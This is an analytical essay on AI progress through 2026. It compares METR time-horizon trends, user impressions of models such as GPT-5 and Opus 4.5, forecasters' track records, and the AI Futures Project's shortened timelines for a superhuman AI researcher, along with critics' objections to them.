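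METR's time horizons show no comparable break. If the horizon had doubled every 135 days from o3's 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, it would have reached about 4 hours 50 minutes by late November. Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, almost exactly on that trend. A tenfold increase over GPT-5's horizon would have required 3.3 doublings, which take well over a year at that rate. The actual increase was about 1.1 doublings in three and a half months.

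Woolf may have meant the quality of the code, not the length of the task. But Kokotajlo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in April. They found that the new models continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024, while the real-world shift "may have been" even bigger because coding agents had become so much more useful and popular. One would expect this if a model on the trend had crossed a threshold.

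One measured series did start rising faster at about this time. METR assessed Anthropic's progress using AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

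This is evidence of acceleration, but programmers can't have noticed it in November. If the pace of progress nearly doubles, one month brings just under one extra month of progress, which is hard to distinguish from a good release. The change in pace became visible only after many more models, including some that Anthropic had not released.

The reports of a leap also came weeks after the models were released. On 13 November Willison thought that GPT-5.1's drawings of a pelican on a bicycle felt like "a regression from GPT-5", although he later counted it among the models that made November a turning point. When Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, he wrote about how hard it had become to evaluate new models. He described the inflection point on 4 January, after programmers had used the models on real projects for weeks. METR's score for Opus 4.5 was available by mid-January, so users were not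 far ahead of the measurements, if at all.

### The disappointment with GPT-5

In August 2025, many users who had waited more than two years for GPT-5 found it a modest improvement. It scored 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's test, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4.

That small step is weak evidence about the pace of the year as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress was roughly 50% faster than its historical average while many people complained about a slowdown.

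The users' disappointment had some basis, though. Extrapolating from o3 at the 135-day rate gives 2 hours 44 minutes for GPT-5, so the model was about five weeks behind that trend. Greenblatt also thought the year's figures could reflect a single jump at o3, followed by progress closer to the historical average. In that case, o3 was unusually good and GPT-5 was roughly on the older trend.

A five-week gap is too small to explain why people reacted so differently to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and the measurements are not precise enough to establish that the gap exists. Expectations are a better explanation. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could each do things their predecessors could not. OpenAI's next big advance was models that reason at length before they answer, which it released as o1 and o3 before GPT-5. People who had used o3 had therefore already seen much of what they might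 otherwise have credited to GPT-5. Wildeford called GPT-5 a small step for intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people" in the headline.

One commenter in tdo's thread saw no way for a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon to appear that year, and took the result as strong evidence against a scenario of very rapid progress. Greenblatt, who relied on numbers rather than on how the model felt to use, cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days.

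At that rate the horizon would have been about 11 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. METR's later figure for recent models is about a working week. The comparison is imperfect because the task suite is new, but Greenblatt's forecast was almost certainly too slow. The careful measurements of August 2025 showed that progress had not stalled, but they gave little indication of how fast it would go next.

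### The forecasting record

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most groups had underestimated progress, even though people often discount enthusiastic reports about AI as exaggerated. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

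| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
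| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, less than two years after the survey. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

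He blames two mistakes for his forecasts of slower progress than actually occurred. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between what that trend and the older one predicted. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, when the same steady progress would later take a score from 10% to 20%.

These misses are related because results in mathematics, programming and time horizons all depend on the same few models. When the fast trend unexpectedly continued, nearly every forecast turned out too low. If the trend had reverted, the same forecasters might all have been too optimistic. They were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment, so their errors were more about what models can do than about their economic effects.

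Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exact on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). It was somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and 20 points low on the cybersecurity test Cybench.

Company leaders do worse on a list of famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had scored five predictions by early September, four of them as misses. The misses include Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. Five cases are too few to refute Todd, but they are a reason not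 to apply his "slightly too optimistic" to every bold statement by a chief executive.

Even a well-informed forecast can quickly become outdated. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks she thought this forecast was much too conservative. By November, METR's estimate had reached roughly 40 hours.

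### The AI Futures update

The boldest current claim about pace comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts had barely changed as of August. On 10 November, the group sharply shortened its timelines.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Before this update, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them and gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

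Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as their biggest source. METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is consistent with METR's index estimate, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. Under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

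A 1.7-fold speedup in progress would also require much more than a 1.7-fold gain in each employee's productivity, because progress depends on computing power as well as people's work.

The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
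| Extend what workers say about their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it appears because the last two methods both start from evidence about Anthropic, and the second relies on self-reports, which the group admits may be too high. The predicted date of February also depends on when the acceleration began. If AI was already speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, growth since then has been slower than in the model's typical run, and the predicted date becomes later.

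The crucial number, METR's estimate of the acceleration, is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold. Mowshowitz notes that this is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year. It would have justified a much smaller update.

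METR gave two possible reasons for the gap between Anthropic's 1.9 and the average of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If Anthropic really is accelerating alone, the lower average is not reassuring, because a single company could build the first superhuman researcher. The average is mainly useful as a sign that the Anthropic figure could be an artefact.

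Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. METR's team had good access, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks and holding around fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public index. That is plausible, though METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous.

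Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The two organisations relied on much of the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

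Naam, the most prominent critic, argues that work inside AI companies is far messier than benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. He extrapolates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 from METR's data and capability-index scores. His ratios imply that OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks was about 12 minutes, and Google's about nine.

Naam's claim about growth is more important than his point about the gap in level, which is not a strong objection because METR's 80% figures are so unreliable and the companies define tasks differently. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, fast progress on benchmarks is not carrying over fully into research. But four months is a short period, and Naam has little data from Anthropic, the company on which the November update mainly depends.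 He and Lifland's group could both be right about the companies they studied. If Anthropic published figures comparable to OpenAI's, as Naam demands, they would do more to settle the dispute than another extrapolation.

A further objection is that METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks, while a superhuman researcher would also have to judge which questions are worth asking. Newsroom America points out that companies can train models in coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but that choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models have designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The AI Futures forecast depends on research taste improving quickly from here, but the public evidence is weakest for this ability.

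### Early signal or novelty?

Some people treat expert users' reports as early evidence of leaps that benchmarks later confirm. Their best case is November 2025, when programmers said that agents had become dependable and adoption grew quickly. A year later, METR found that one company's progress had sped up from about that time. They can also point to Fable 5, whose results on paid freelance projects supported the users who had called it a leap.

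In both cases, though, users were right that a model could do work that earlier models could not. They had little evidence about how fast models were improving. METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 fit the existing trend, and the faster growth in Anthropic's index became clear only with scores that users couldn't see.

The opposing view is that users' impressions depend on how new a model feels and when they get access to it. Users who had already tried o3 were underwhelmed by GPT-5, even though progress was faster that year, and those who had to wait for Fable saw two months of improvement in a single day. But novelty can't explain why programmers were still praising the November models in February, after three months of daily use. Reports written after weeks of work are much better evidence than first-day verdicts, as Willison's pelican tests suggest.

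A user's list of leaps might eventually provide evidence about the pace of change. If progress is steady and a person's jobs vary widely in length, new jobs should become possible at fairly regular intervals, and acceleration would shorten those intervals. The first interval between Willison's turning points is about seven months, and the second is three or four. Jozefiak's three models came out in February, June and September, so his intervals are four months and just under three.

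Both lists are consistent with accelerating progress, but each contains only two intervals. Both men also chose their leaps in hindsight, and recent releases are easier to remember. The record would be better if users spent a month with every new model, including the unimpressive ones, and then wrote down which of their tasks it could do that the previous model could not.
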